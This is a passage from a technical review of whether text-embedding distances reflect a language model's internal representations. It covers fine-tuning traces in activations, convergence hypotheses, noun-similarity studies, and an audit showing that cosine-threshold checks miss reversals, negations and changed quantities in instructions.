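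An embedding model built this way therefore can't serve as a record of what reinforcement learning did to the target. It hides some of the change in the overall arrangement. The local differences that remain could come from the reinforcement learning or partly from the contrastive training, since two contrastive runs from the same starting model might also differ in which neighbours are close. Comparing two such runs would give a baseline. Anyone with the weights needed to build an embedding model can also read the activations directly, which avoids the problem.

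### Why a fixed distance cannot register fine-tuning

Write h(x) for the target model's activation for text x before fine-tuning, and h′(x) for its activation afterwards. The change in the internal distance between two prompts x and y is

[1 − cos(h′(x), h′(y))] − [1 − cos(h(x), h(y))]

For the recipe and the review in the rearranged row of the table, this is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the two texts have moved apart. The formula for embedding distance doesn't include the target model, so the corresponding change is always zero. Even an embedding model that matched the original target perfectly would give the same distances after the target had changed. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to refuse questions about medication, and the model now represents "What is the right dose of ibuprofen?" much more like a request for something dangerous. The embedding distance between that question and the dangerous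 request will not change, so stable distances between prompts across versions show only that the embedding model stayed the same.

That stability is useful for other purposes. A researcher can choose a varied set of prompts once, use it for every version of a model, and compare the different versions' answers on a common scale.

Embeddings of the target model's answers can pick up only those effects of fine-tuning that change the answers. In Laubrock's results, the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts in 23 of 36 combinations of model version and type of text. Embeddings of those answers would be identical for almost every text, although probes could separate the human texts from the AI ones well in all the models. One-word answers are an extreme case, and longer answers would probably reveal more.

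A change in the answers also doesn't show what changed inside the model. In Apertus, fine-tuning altered the judgments of the textbook summaries, but from the middle layers on, the activations for the summaries reflected none of that change. A researcher who saw only the new answers might wrongly conclude that the model now represented the summaries differently.

### When the drift is the finding

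Changes in activations can be the best available evidence of what training did to a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had acquired narrow habits or beliefs through fine-tuning. Some had learned false facts about baking, others gave risky financial advice or played a word-guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

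Their method doesn't need the training data:

1. Run 10,000 unrelated web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the activations for the first five tokens at the middle layer.
3. Subtract the old activations from the new ones, and average the differences at each position over all the texts.
4. Find out which words the average difference corresponds to, by inserting it into a simple prompt and looking at the tokens the model then predicts.

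For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the web texts had nothing to do with cats. At the most informative position, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the group of models. The researchers also added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

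They then tested whether this helps to identify the training. They gave the words and altered answers to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also put five prompts to the models before and after fine-tuning. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91 per cent of the 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models, using up to 50 prompts, did so for 39 per cent. For detailed descriptions, the figures were 30 and 1 per cent. The chat-only agent read the answers in full, and embedding them would add no information, so 39 per cent is a fair guide to what outputs alone revealed here, though better prompts might have revealed more.

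Minder and colleagues also used an embedding model to measure how closely the altered answers resembled the training data, and found them highly similar. Embedding distance worked well for comparing the texts, but the researchers first had to change the model's activations to produce texts worth comparing.

These traces are unusually strong because the training was so narrow. When every training example is about the same subject, a model can do better by always favouring that subject, even at the start of an unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after the broad fine-tuning that turns a model into a chat assistant. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and when the amounts were equal, none of the agents could reliably identify the training. In some models, the added text also made the false facts harder to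 learn. This method may therefore find little when a developer trains on mixed data.

The method also depends on a shift shared by all texts. CKA does not measure this shift, so comparing the cat-loving model with its original by CKA alone would not have revealed the preference for cats.

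## Do embedding distances match the distances inside the model?

Similarity matrices for any set of texts can be computed from both an embedding model and the activations of an open-weight model. Correlating the two matrices directly tests whether embedding distances can substitute for internal ones. Researchers have mostly run this test on single words, where older word vectors match the activations only weakly. The evidence for whole sentences is indirect.

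### Five thousand nouns in eight models

Schiekiera and colleagues ran the most thorough test as part of their word-association study. They tested eight instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 common English nouns. At every layer of every model, they subtracted the average activation from each noun's activation and computed the cosine similarity between each pair of nouns. They then correlated these similarities with similarities from five other sources.

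Two of the sources lie outside the models. The first is FastText, a set of fixed vectors learned from web text, one per word. The second is BERT's last-layer activation for each noun in the phrase "This is a ...". BERT is the oldest of the models that Denning and colleagues tested on the lawyer and the author.

Two more sources are the model's own answers in two tasks. In forced choice, the model picks two nouns out of 16 that are related to a given noun. Given "dog" and a list that includes "banana", "violin", "cat" and "leash", it should pick "cat" and "leash". Each noun was the given noun in 313 trials, which together listed every other noun exactly once. In free association, the model produces five words in response to a noun, and it did this 126 times per noun. The two tasks took more than 17.5 million trials. Two nouns count as similar if the model gave similar answers to both, with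 less weight on words that it gave for almost every noun.

The last source is a consensus, which is the average of the activation similarities in the other seven models.

A noun's activation depends on the text around it, so the researchers extracted it in four ways: averaged over 50 web sentences, inside a question about the word's meaning, and inside the instructions for each of the two tasks.

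| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with activations | Range over the four extraction methods | Overlap of 5 nearest nouns | Overlap of 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 0.57–0.80 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Own forced choices | 0.43 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Own free associations | 0.18 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.18 | lower |
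| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

These correlations are averages over all layers, so a well-chosen layer would do better.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one list of numbers that a straight-line prediction from the other list accounts for. FastText's correlation of 0.2 gives 4 per cent, and the highest correlation for the consensus, 0.8, gives 64 per cent.

These correlations also indicate how often we could use FastText to pick correctly which of two pairs of nouns is closer together inside Llama. If both sets of similarities roughly follow a bell curve, we would be right 56 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.2 and 80 per cent at 0.8, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

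Schiekiera and colleagues write that forced choices recover about 58 per cent (0.43 divided by 0.74) of the consensus's alignment with the target model. In shared variance, the ratio is only about a third, since the forced choices account for 18 per cent and the consensus for 55 per cent.

FastText looks better on the closest nouns alone. It shares 15 per cent of a noun's five nearest neighbours with the activations, compared with 0.1 per cent for random lists. For the 200 nearest, it shares 21 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random lists. The model's forced choices correlate with its activations more than twice as strongly as FastText does, but they are only slightly better at finding the five nearest nouns. A plausible reason is that nearly any system trained on English puts "cat" near "dog". The correlation depends mostly on pairs like "violin" and "ceiling", which have no obvious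 right answer, so systems can differ on them.

### Does a model's own behaviour add anything?

The researchers also fitted a regression to predict activation similarities, using pairs drawn from 4,000 nouns, and tested it on all 499,500 pairs of the remaining 1,000. With FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors, it explained 56.9 per cent of the variance on average. Adding the model's own forced choices and free associations raised this to 58.7 per cent.

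The forced choices contain some information about the particular model, but on average they add little to what the other models' activations already provide. One exception was Gemma-2-9B with activations averaged over web sentences, where the forced choices added 15.9 percentage points.

The layer that best matches the forced choices also depends on the extraction method, so nobody can name one layer as the place where a model keeps the meaning of "dog". The best layer was about 30 per cent of the way through the network when the prompt focused on the word, and about 72 per cent when the researchers averaged over web sentences.

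### How far the noun study carries

We can't infer a modern embedding model's score from FastText's 0.20. FastText and BERT are both old, and neither had the contrastive training that puts related texts close together. EmbeddingGemma 2 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B might match the activations much better, especially since both started as language models. But they might also match less well than hoped, because contrastive training changes the representations they started with.

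The test set is also narrow. It contains only frequent English nouns, while people who use embedding distances to study a language model usually embed prompts or answers.

The consensus has a built-in advantage over the two outside sources. The other seven models process each noun in the same prompts as the target, so any effect the prompts have on all the models alike raises the agreement. FastText uses no prompts. The eight models are also similar in design and size, and were probably trained on much of the same web text.

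Computing the consensus takes activations from several open models, so it is also not an embedding distance. But people who study a closed model could run their texts through a handful of open models and use the average internal distances in place of an embedding model's. For these nouns, the average would have been a far better guide than FastText to the distances inside a model left out of it. Only OpenAI could check whether this also works for GPT-6 Astra.

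### Tests with real embedding models

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) make the most direct comparison with purpose-built embedding models. They paired text-embedding models with language models and measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours each pair shared. They used common English words because their frequency in ordinary text is easy to measure.

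The two kinds of model agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, consistently across pairs. The researchers suggest that each model's vector for a word contains random error proportional to one over the square root of the word's frequency, just as the error of an average shrinks with sample size. On this account, a word that is 100 times as common has a tenth of the error. Schiekiera and colleagues saw a similar trend when they compared forced choices with activations. The correlation was 0.37 for the least frequent third of their nouns and 0.47 for the most frequent third.

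If the trend carries over to longer texts, embedding distances match the distances inside the model less closely for prompts full of drug names or legal terms than for prompts about dogs and kitchens. Bangachev and colleagues also found that subtracting each model's average vector and scaling the results to length 1 consistently improved agreement, so there is little reason to skip this step.

An earlier comparison, *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025), correlated the similarities of 2.1 billion word pairs across older and newer models. In a related test of how models rank word pairs, Meta's LLaMA3 agreed relatively well with LASER, an older sentence-embedding model. OpenAI's embedding model ADA was closer to SBERT, another older embedding model, and to Google's PaLM. Some embedding models will therefore match a given target better than others.

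Gorbett and Jana measured how well embedding models agree with one another on whole texts, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, services from Google and Cohere, and two open models. Similarity between pairs of these models, measured by CKA, ranged from 0.595 to 0.881. They also tested whether a classifier trained on one model's vectors worked on another's after a linear map. In one test, a news-topic classifier trained on OpenAI's vectors scored 92.6 per cent on those vectors and 91.9 per cent on mapped vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They also found CKA above 0.5 for many pairs of ordinary language models.

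Those results suggest that the choice of embedding model matters less than expected. They don't show that embedding models resemble language models, because the researchers report results for the two groups separately. Embedding models could easily resemble each other because they were all trained on questions paired with answers.

No published study seems to have tested a current embedding model against a language model's activations on whole sentences. The case for the outside measure is incomplete without this comparison, because most users of embedding distances implicitly rely on it.

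The test would not be hard to run. One would embed about 2,000 texts of the kind under study, run them through several open models, and keep one averaged vector per layer. For a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these vectors take up about 524 MB. The average should leave out the first token, as in the work of Cárdenas Piepereit, because its activation would dominate the others. One would then compute the correlation and the neighbour overlap at each layer, and repeat both with the texts shuffled to measure chance agreement. The agreement between the language models would give a realistic ceiling for both measures.

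### Why expect agreement at all?

The main theoretical reason to expect a match is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, as neural networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data or different kinds of data. For example, a photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" can describe the same event, so a good enough model of either photographs or sentences should arrange events in a similar way.

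If the hypothesis is right, an embedding model and a language model represent the same arrangement, and as both improve, distances in one become a better guide to distances in the other.

The best-known evidence compares text with images. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, then counted shared nearest neighbours. For example, a ferry counts as a shared neighbour of a harbour if its picture is among the ten nearest to the harbour's picture and its caption is among the ten nearest to the harbour's caption. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

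Even in 2024, the trend depended on the measure. Bangachev and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues themselves reported only a very weak trend with CKA.

### The corrections of 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the apparent convergence comes from model size. Larger models have vectors with more dimensions, which can raise some similarity scores even between unrelated activations. For CKA, the score expected by chance is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary, divided by the number of items. With 1,024 items, two unrelated models that each vary evenly in 100 directions would score about 0.10, and two that vary in 400 directions would score about 0.39. Neighbour overlap is barely affected, because two random lists of ten neighbours share about 1 per cent of their entries regardless of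 the number of dimensions.

Larger models also have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance alone when there are more layers to compare.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture has a random one, and recomputing the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They take as a threshold a score that shuffled data reach only 5 per cent of the time, and rescale the real score:

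calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold becomes 0. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which items are close to which, but not on how far apart the items are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

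This finding means there is little evidence that larger models have more of their overall arrangement in common, but two models may still share some of it.

Even the loss of the trend is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can result from calibrating the best match over layers. The threshold then depends on the layers that vary in the most directions, which may not be the layers where the two models match. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, which would mean that larger models agree much less with vision models, and that is hard to believe. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either at mid depth or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They consider overall convergence an open question, which seems right.

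The evidence from neighbours is also limited, because the overlap depends on the size of the dataset. Shi and colleagues discuss another group's test with as many as a million images and captions, in which the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours collapsed. The overlap persisted only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the dataset. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 items but the closest thousandth of 1 per cent of a million, so in the larger dataset an item has to be extremely similar to be included. The models may agree that a harbour belongs with boats and still disagree on which ten of 10,000 boat pictures are the closest.

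Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale, because the overlap stayed nearly stable in their tests when they kept the proportion fixed. But this result doesn't establish detailed agreement. Anyone who reports a neighbour overlap should therefore state both the collection size and the number of neighbours.

### Text compared with text

None of the image results apply directly to embedding distances, because an embedding model and a language model both process text. The two probably agree better than a vision model and a language model do. The relevant evidence is how well different text models agree.

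Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models on sentences, including two sets of 10,000 from the web. Eight are BERT-style encoders, two are versions of GPT-2, and six are newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with at most about 7 billion parameters. None is a dedicated embedding model. They averaged each sentence's token activations at the next-to-last layer, then correlated the similarities between sentences across models.

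Over all pairs of web sentences, the average correlation was about 0.53. It dropped to about 0.10 for pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest in at least one of the two models, and to about 0.31 for the 2,000 nearest.

This need not contradict Gröger and colleagues, who found that close neighbours were what survived, or the noun study, where the consensus shared half of a noun's five nearest neighbours with the target. The measures differ, and two models can agree on which items are neighbours but disagree on their order. If two models list the same ten neighbours for a bread recipe but rank them in unrelated orders, the neighbour overlap is perfect, although the correlation among those ten distances is about zero.

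Part of the drop probably also comes from keeping only close pairs, which narrows the range of distances and so usually lowers a correlation. Some of the pairs kept are close in only one of the two models, which lowers it further. The 0.10 correlation is therefore good evidence that small differences among close neighbours in one model predict little about small differences in another, but not that close neighbours agree less than distant sentences do.

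High scores on small sets should be interpreted with similar care. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) reports alignment of 0.83 to 0.93 among Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. The score compares each item's 15 nearest neighbors in a set of only 108 items, which is a lenient test. These models were also trained on the same task as each other, which is not the task an embedding model is trained on.

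### What the shared part consists of

Wu and Khosla then tested which features of the sentences produce the agreement. To check whether models agree on more than broad topics, such as sport versus cookery, they made groups of 50 sentences that all express the same meaning and measured agreement within each group. Agreement was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for unrelated sentences, so models do agree on more than topics. Within groups that shared only a grammatical form, agreement fell to 0.33.

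When both models were given shuffled lists of made-up words, their similarities still correlated at 0.31. The correlation was 0.38 for shuffled lists of real words and about 0.48 for ordinary sentences with one noun, verb or adjective replaced by a made-up word. A good part of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on what sentences mean. It may come from spelling, length or the way made-up words break into tokens. If a future study finds a correlation of 0.3 between an embedding model and a language model, the result will be hard to interpret without a baseline from made-up words.

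The researchers also gave one model the original sentences and the other model altered versions. The agreement hardly changed when they turned "The president advised the doctor" into "The doctor advised the president", altered the grammar of embedded clauses, or reversed the order of two sentences. Only changes such as replacing "nobody" with "a person" had a large effect, cutting the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18.

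Two models can therefore agree well overall without agreeing on who advised whom, because their agreement comes largely from the words in the sentences. This fits the finding that activations for the sentences about the lawyer and the author depended more on shared words and grammar than on who saved whom. A high correlation between an embedding model and a target model on ordinary sentences would not show that they respond alike when the roles in a sentence are swapped.

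### Why close texts can match when distances don't

Bangachev and colleagues propose a simple model of how two systems can share neighbours but not distances. Every text has a few attributes, such as being about food or giving instructions. Which attributes it has depends only on the text. Each model then represents the text as

vector = sum of (weight × direction) over the text's attributes + error

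The weights, directions and errors differ from model to model. If the directions are almost at right angles to each other, the similarity of two texts depends on the attributes they share and on how heavily the model weights those attributes.

In an invented example, a bread recipe has the attributes food and instructions, plus one that no other text has. Each of the other texts also has three attributes. Model A gives food a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1, while model B gives instructions a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1. The example assumes no error.

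| Compared with the bread recipe | Shared attributes | Cosine in model A | Cosine in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | food, instructions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Restaurant review | food | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Guide to filling in a tax form | instructions | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Both models place the cake recipe closest because it shares the most attributes, but they place the review and the tax guide completely differently. An embedding model trained on web searches might well weight attributes differently from a language model trained to predict the next word. Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect this. In their example of the merger and the surgery, the activation just before "done" may reflect the coming word more than the subject.

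The theory assumes that models encode attributes as directions that add together. Researchers commonly use this as a working assumption, but they haven't established that it holds for all of a model's activations.

Different training objectives can also change distances without changing their order. Shi and colleagues prove this for two contrastive objectives in an idealized setting with unlimited data. One objective is InfoNCE, the usual loss for embedding models. If the InfoNCE model gives a cosine s, the other model gives

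exp((s − 1)/τ)

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.5, cosines of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 become 0.67, 0.45 and 0.14. Every ranking and every list of neighbours stays the same, but the distances do not. The proof doesn't cover a language model trained to predict the next token, so it shows what could happen between an embedding model and a target, not what does.

### Nearly the same outputs, different distances

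*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can assign almost the same probabilities to every output and still have dissimilar representations. Comparing outputs alone therefore can't establish that two models represent texts the same way.

The proof considers models that assign more and more probability to their top answer. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the next word is "flour" after the bread recipe, "delicious" after the restaurant review and "income" after the tax form. A model scores each word by the dot product of its activation for the text and the word's vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. Each word's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the activation for the text that the word follows.

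| Text | Activation in model A | Activation in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 50 × (1, 0) | 50 × (1, 0) |
| Restaurant review | 50 × (0.8, 0.6) | 50 × (0, 1) |
| Tax form | 50 × (0, 1) | 50 × (0.8, 0.6) |

In both models, the right word scores 50 and no other word scores more than 40. Since probabilities depend on the exponentials of the scores, both models give the right word a probability above 99.99 per cent for every text. Every word therefore has nearly the same probability in both models, and their answers would almost never differ. The models would differ noticeably only in the log probabilities of very unlikely words. Yet the cosine between the recipe and the review is 0.8 in model A and 0 in model B.

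At most points in a text, real language models are less certain than this and spread their probability over many words. Matching all of those probabilities would restrict the activations much more than matching three confident answers does. The result is a reason for caution when inferring a model's internals from its outputs, but it doesn't show that similar models usually differ inside.

Even when two models' outputs match perfectly, the distances between their internal representations can differ. Shi and colleagues consider a model whose outputs are a linear function of its last representation h, written Wh. Multiplying h by any invertible matrix V and replacing W with WV⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. A rotation would preserve the distances, but V can also stretch some directions and squeeze others, changing which texts are close.

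Because of this freedom, the distances can depend on how the model is trained. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simple linear network that learns to reproduce its input, the random starting weights can permanently affect the distances, no matter how much data is used. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training, removes this effect. Their tests confirmed the main predictions in that network, but results on more realistic networks contradicted several of them, so it's unclear how much of this applies to a large language model.

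Two models with matching answers may have different internal distances, so someone who embeds a closed model's answers can't determine its internal distances by collecting more of them.

### Near neighbours, rank order and long distances

Embedding distances are most trustworthy for near neighbours. If an embedding model puts two prompts very close together in a large and varied collection, it is reasonable to guess that a language model does too, unless the prompts differ in something like who did what to whom. But the guess is much safer for a group of prompts than for a single pair. FastText got fewer than one in five of a noun's nearest neighbours right, and even the consensus of seven language models got only about half. Despite many individual errors, embedding distances can still support a claim that prompts about medication generally lie near prompts about poisons, but they can't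 reliably identify the nearest neighbour of a particular prompt.

Rank order is useful when the gap between similarities is large. If an embedding model gives a bread recipe a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a cake recipe and 0.2 with a tax form, the same order probably holds inside most language models. A gap as small as 0.62 versus 0.58 is weaker evidence. Even two measures of similarity that correlate at 0.8 would order about one in five randomly chosen comparisons differently, mostly where the gap is small. Checking the order with a second embedding model also helps, although both embedding models can make the same mistake.

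Long distances are the least reliable. In the attribute model of Bangachev and colleagues, the similarity between two texts with no shared attributes comes only from error and accidental overlap between directions. If an embedding model gives one unrelated pair a cosine of 0.05 and another 0.10, that is no reason to think the target model also puts the second pair closer together. Similarly, two far-apart clusters on a map of prompts may be real in the target model, but the distance between them may reflect only the embedding model.

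## What does embedding similarity miss or distort?

An embedding distance can misrepresent how similar two texts are, regardless of what the target model represents. The best-documented problem is that texts with similar wording can have close embeddings even when their meanings differ.

### Small edits that reverse the meaning

Removing two words from "Do not delete the customer records" gives the opposite instruction, "Delete the customer records". "Leave every client's file in place" amounts to the same instruction as the original but shares no words with it.

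Jaccard overlap, a simple measure of shared wording, is the number of distinct words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. It is 4/6, or 0.67, between the original and its reversal, and 0 between the original and its paraphrase.

Real texts often follow this pattern, because people reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured an average overlap of about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A program that only counted shared words would therefore rate reversals as much closer to the original than restatements. Wording is a confounder because it varies along with meaning and can produce a difference in scores by itself.

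Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested how much wording affects current models. They compared an original sentence with a paraphrase and a distractor, which had similar wording but a different meaning. A model passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Two leading embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were nearly perfect when the distractor mainly swapped a name or another entity. They did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did something to whom.

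Ordinary language models have the same weakness. Rizwan and colleagues found such failures throughout Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, most often around the middle layers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in nine language models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, internal states were more similar when words shared a form than when they shared a meaning. On that pattern, the states for "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank" would be more alike than the states for "savings bank" and "lender".

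An embedding distance can therefore misrepresent meaning and still roughly reflect a target model's activations, if both depend on wording in the same way. But on the swapped entities, the embedding models did better than the ordinary language models, so their distances would capture the meaning while misrepresenting the target's activations.

### The audit of cosine thresholds

Frias's August 2026 audit covers automatic checks, in software built on language models, that embed two texts and treat them as equivalent if their cosine similarity is above a fixed threshold. For example, an answer grader in the toolkit LlamaIndex accepts an answer at 0.8, and a filter in LangChain, a similar toolkit, drops a document as redundant at 0.95.

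To separate meaning from wording, Frias wrote four variants of each original text, with either the same or the opposite decision, in either close or distant wording. For the instruction about customer records, they could be:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Do not delete the client records" | "Leave every client's file in place" |
| Opposite decision | "Delete the customer records" | "Wipe all files we hold on clients" |

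In each column, the two sentences share about the same number of words with the original, so the amount of overlap can't explain a difference between their scores. Frias used ten originals for each of two tasks, deciding whether two hypotheses are distinct and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. Frias ran the resulting 80 pairs, ten in each cell of each task, through nine configurations of seven embedding models.

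The results are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC used earlier for probes. Here, AUROC is the chance that a random pair with the same decision has a higher cosine similarity than a random pair with opposite decisions. An AUROC of 0 means that every opposite-decision pair has a higher cosine similarity than every same-decision pair.

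| What the cosine has to separate | AUROC across the nine configurations |
|---|---|
| Close from distant wording, with the decision held fixed | 0.975–1.000 |
| Same from opposite decision, with wording matched | 0.440–0.815 |
| Same decision in distant words from opposite decision in close words | 0.000–0.040 |

Someone who wrote test pairs without considering overlap would probably get a result like the last row and conclude that embeddings get meaning backwards. When wording was matched, the typical configuration scored about 0.73, so its cosines do contain information about the decision. The most direct comparison was between a complete reversal and a paraphrase that each had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original. The two strongest models scored 0.79 to 0.90 on it.

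Wording still affected similarity much more than the decision did, which makes a fixed threshold nearly useless. The best thresholds for closely worded and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56. Frias tested five thresholds already in use and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on matching pairs and the accuracy on opposite pairs. The median was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and no combination of model, task and threshold exceeded 0.700.

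An early version of Frias's work claimed that reversing an instruction moves its embedding less than restating it does. This was true in all 180 comparisons, but overlap confounded these comparisons too. When overlap was matched, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

### A deployed check that never fired

Frias also audited a check used in a real system to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two versions fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One edit turned "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" into an instruction to administer the drug, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

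The zero is partly due to a very loose threshold. Every harmful edit scored at least 0.832 and passed the check, as did all 15 faithful rewrites. But a stricter threshold would have done little better. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the correct answers, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.6.

The results by type of edit, for two separately written sets of examples, are more surprising:

| Edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
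|---|---|---|
| Weakening "must" to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changing a quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negating the instruction | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleting a constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Texts with weakened obligations or changed quantities nearly always scored as closer to the original than faithful rewrites did, probably because these edits change so little of the text. Negated texts did so only slightly more often than chance here, although negation is reputed to be the worst case for embeddings.

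The audit has only ten pairs per cell, so most individual results are compatible with chance, and even the best score of 0.900 has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One language model generated all the pairs, which are short instructions about software or medicine, and one annotator labelled them. Frias examined only one deployed system from end to end. The general pattern, in which wording dominates the cosine and models differ a lot in how well they separate decisions, is much better supported than any particular number.

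### Negation, hedging and quantities

A model can encode a negation without giving it much influence on the cosine. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text side of a model that matches texts to images. Adding "not" to a concept changed its vector by 31 per cent of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. If both vectors have length 1, a change of that size still leaves a cosine of

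1 − 0.31²/2 = 0.95

A probe that reads the "not" direction could therefore detect a negation that barely lowers the cosine.

Representing *what* a text negates is harder still. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that match texts to sounds. In one of them, WAVE-7B, descriptions that mentioned the same sounds but negated different ones had a similarity of 0.90. "Rain without thunder" and "thunder without rain" would be such a pair. Negating a sound changed the embedding only 12 per cent as much as replacing it with another sound. Both papers study models trained to match text with other media, so text-only embedding models may do better.

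Hedging causes similar trouble. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, compared three sentences with "Global warming is real", using the popular embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 and a version they had trained further on negation and hedging:

| What the sentence claims about global warming | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
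| It is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence is too weak to call it real | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| It is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The original model puts the flat denial closest. A researcher using it to study how sure a language model sounds could easily mistake a confident denial for agreement.

Embedding similarity can miss differences in quantity. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer gives Alice a 20 per cent stake and the wrong one gives her 5 per cent. Across 13 embedding models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, the right answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

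Models built from large language models averaged 56 per cent, and the format of the number mattered. Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached about 70 per cent on percentages but only 52 per cent on four-digit integers. A vector could distinguish 20 from 5 and still fail, because the task also requires the cosine to reflect that 20 is more than 15. For a researcher who uses only distances, though, the practical result is the same as if the vector had not recorded the number.

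### When topic swamps the relation of interest

Researchers usually want to compare texts in a specific way, such as whether two texts express the same position or whether two requests are equally dangerous, rather than measure their general similarity. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is named for the habit of treating a geometric property, such as cosine distance, as a direct measure of a concept like novelty, creativity or bias. The paper raises the question of construct validity, which is whether a measure tracks the concept it is supposed to.

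They show how the problem arises even with an ideal embedding. Suppose a text's vector consists of a part c, which holds the property of interest, and a separate part z, which holds everything else, such as topic, style and length. The cosine between texts i and j is then

cos = (cᵢ · cⱼ + zᵢ · zⱼ) / (√(‖cᵢ‖² + ‖zᵢ‖²) √(‖cⱼ‖² + ‖zⱼ‖²))

Suppose an embedding consists of a number c, which is 1 for texts in favour of a policy and −1 for texts against it, and a topic vector z with norm 3. Two texts that take opposite sides on the same topic have a cosine of (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8. Two texts that take the same side on unrelated topics, whose topic vectors are at right angles, have a cosine of (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. Every embedding encodes the text's position perfectly, but the cosine mostly reflects the topic.

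Li and colleagues also prove that training without labels can isolate such a property only under further assumptions. That proof is less relevant here, because most embedding models learn from pairs of texts chosen as related. The problem with the cosine formula remains regardless of how a model was trained.

They then reviewed 17 influential papers that propose measures of social concepts. Eleven gave solid evidence that their measure was reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. None fully ruled out that the measure tracked something else, such as topic. Reliability doesn't rule this out, because a measure meant for creativity can give perfectly consistent results while tracking topic instead.

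Their worked example builds a gratitude score from sentence embeddings of online comments that people had labelled by emotion. Length and style explained 2 per cent of the variation in this score, while a set of topic features explained 78 per cent. However, the topic features came from word counts, and many grateful comments contain "thanks" or "thank you", so these features probably capture some of the gratitude itself. Adding the embedding score to length, style and topic also improved predictions of the human labels, raising the AUC from 0.966 to 0.983.

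Word frequency can also distort similarity scores. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT's vectors understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments.

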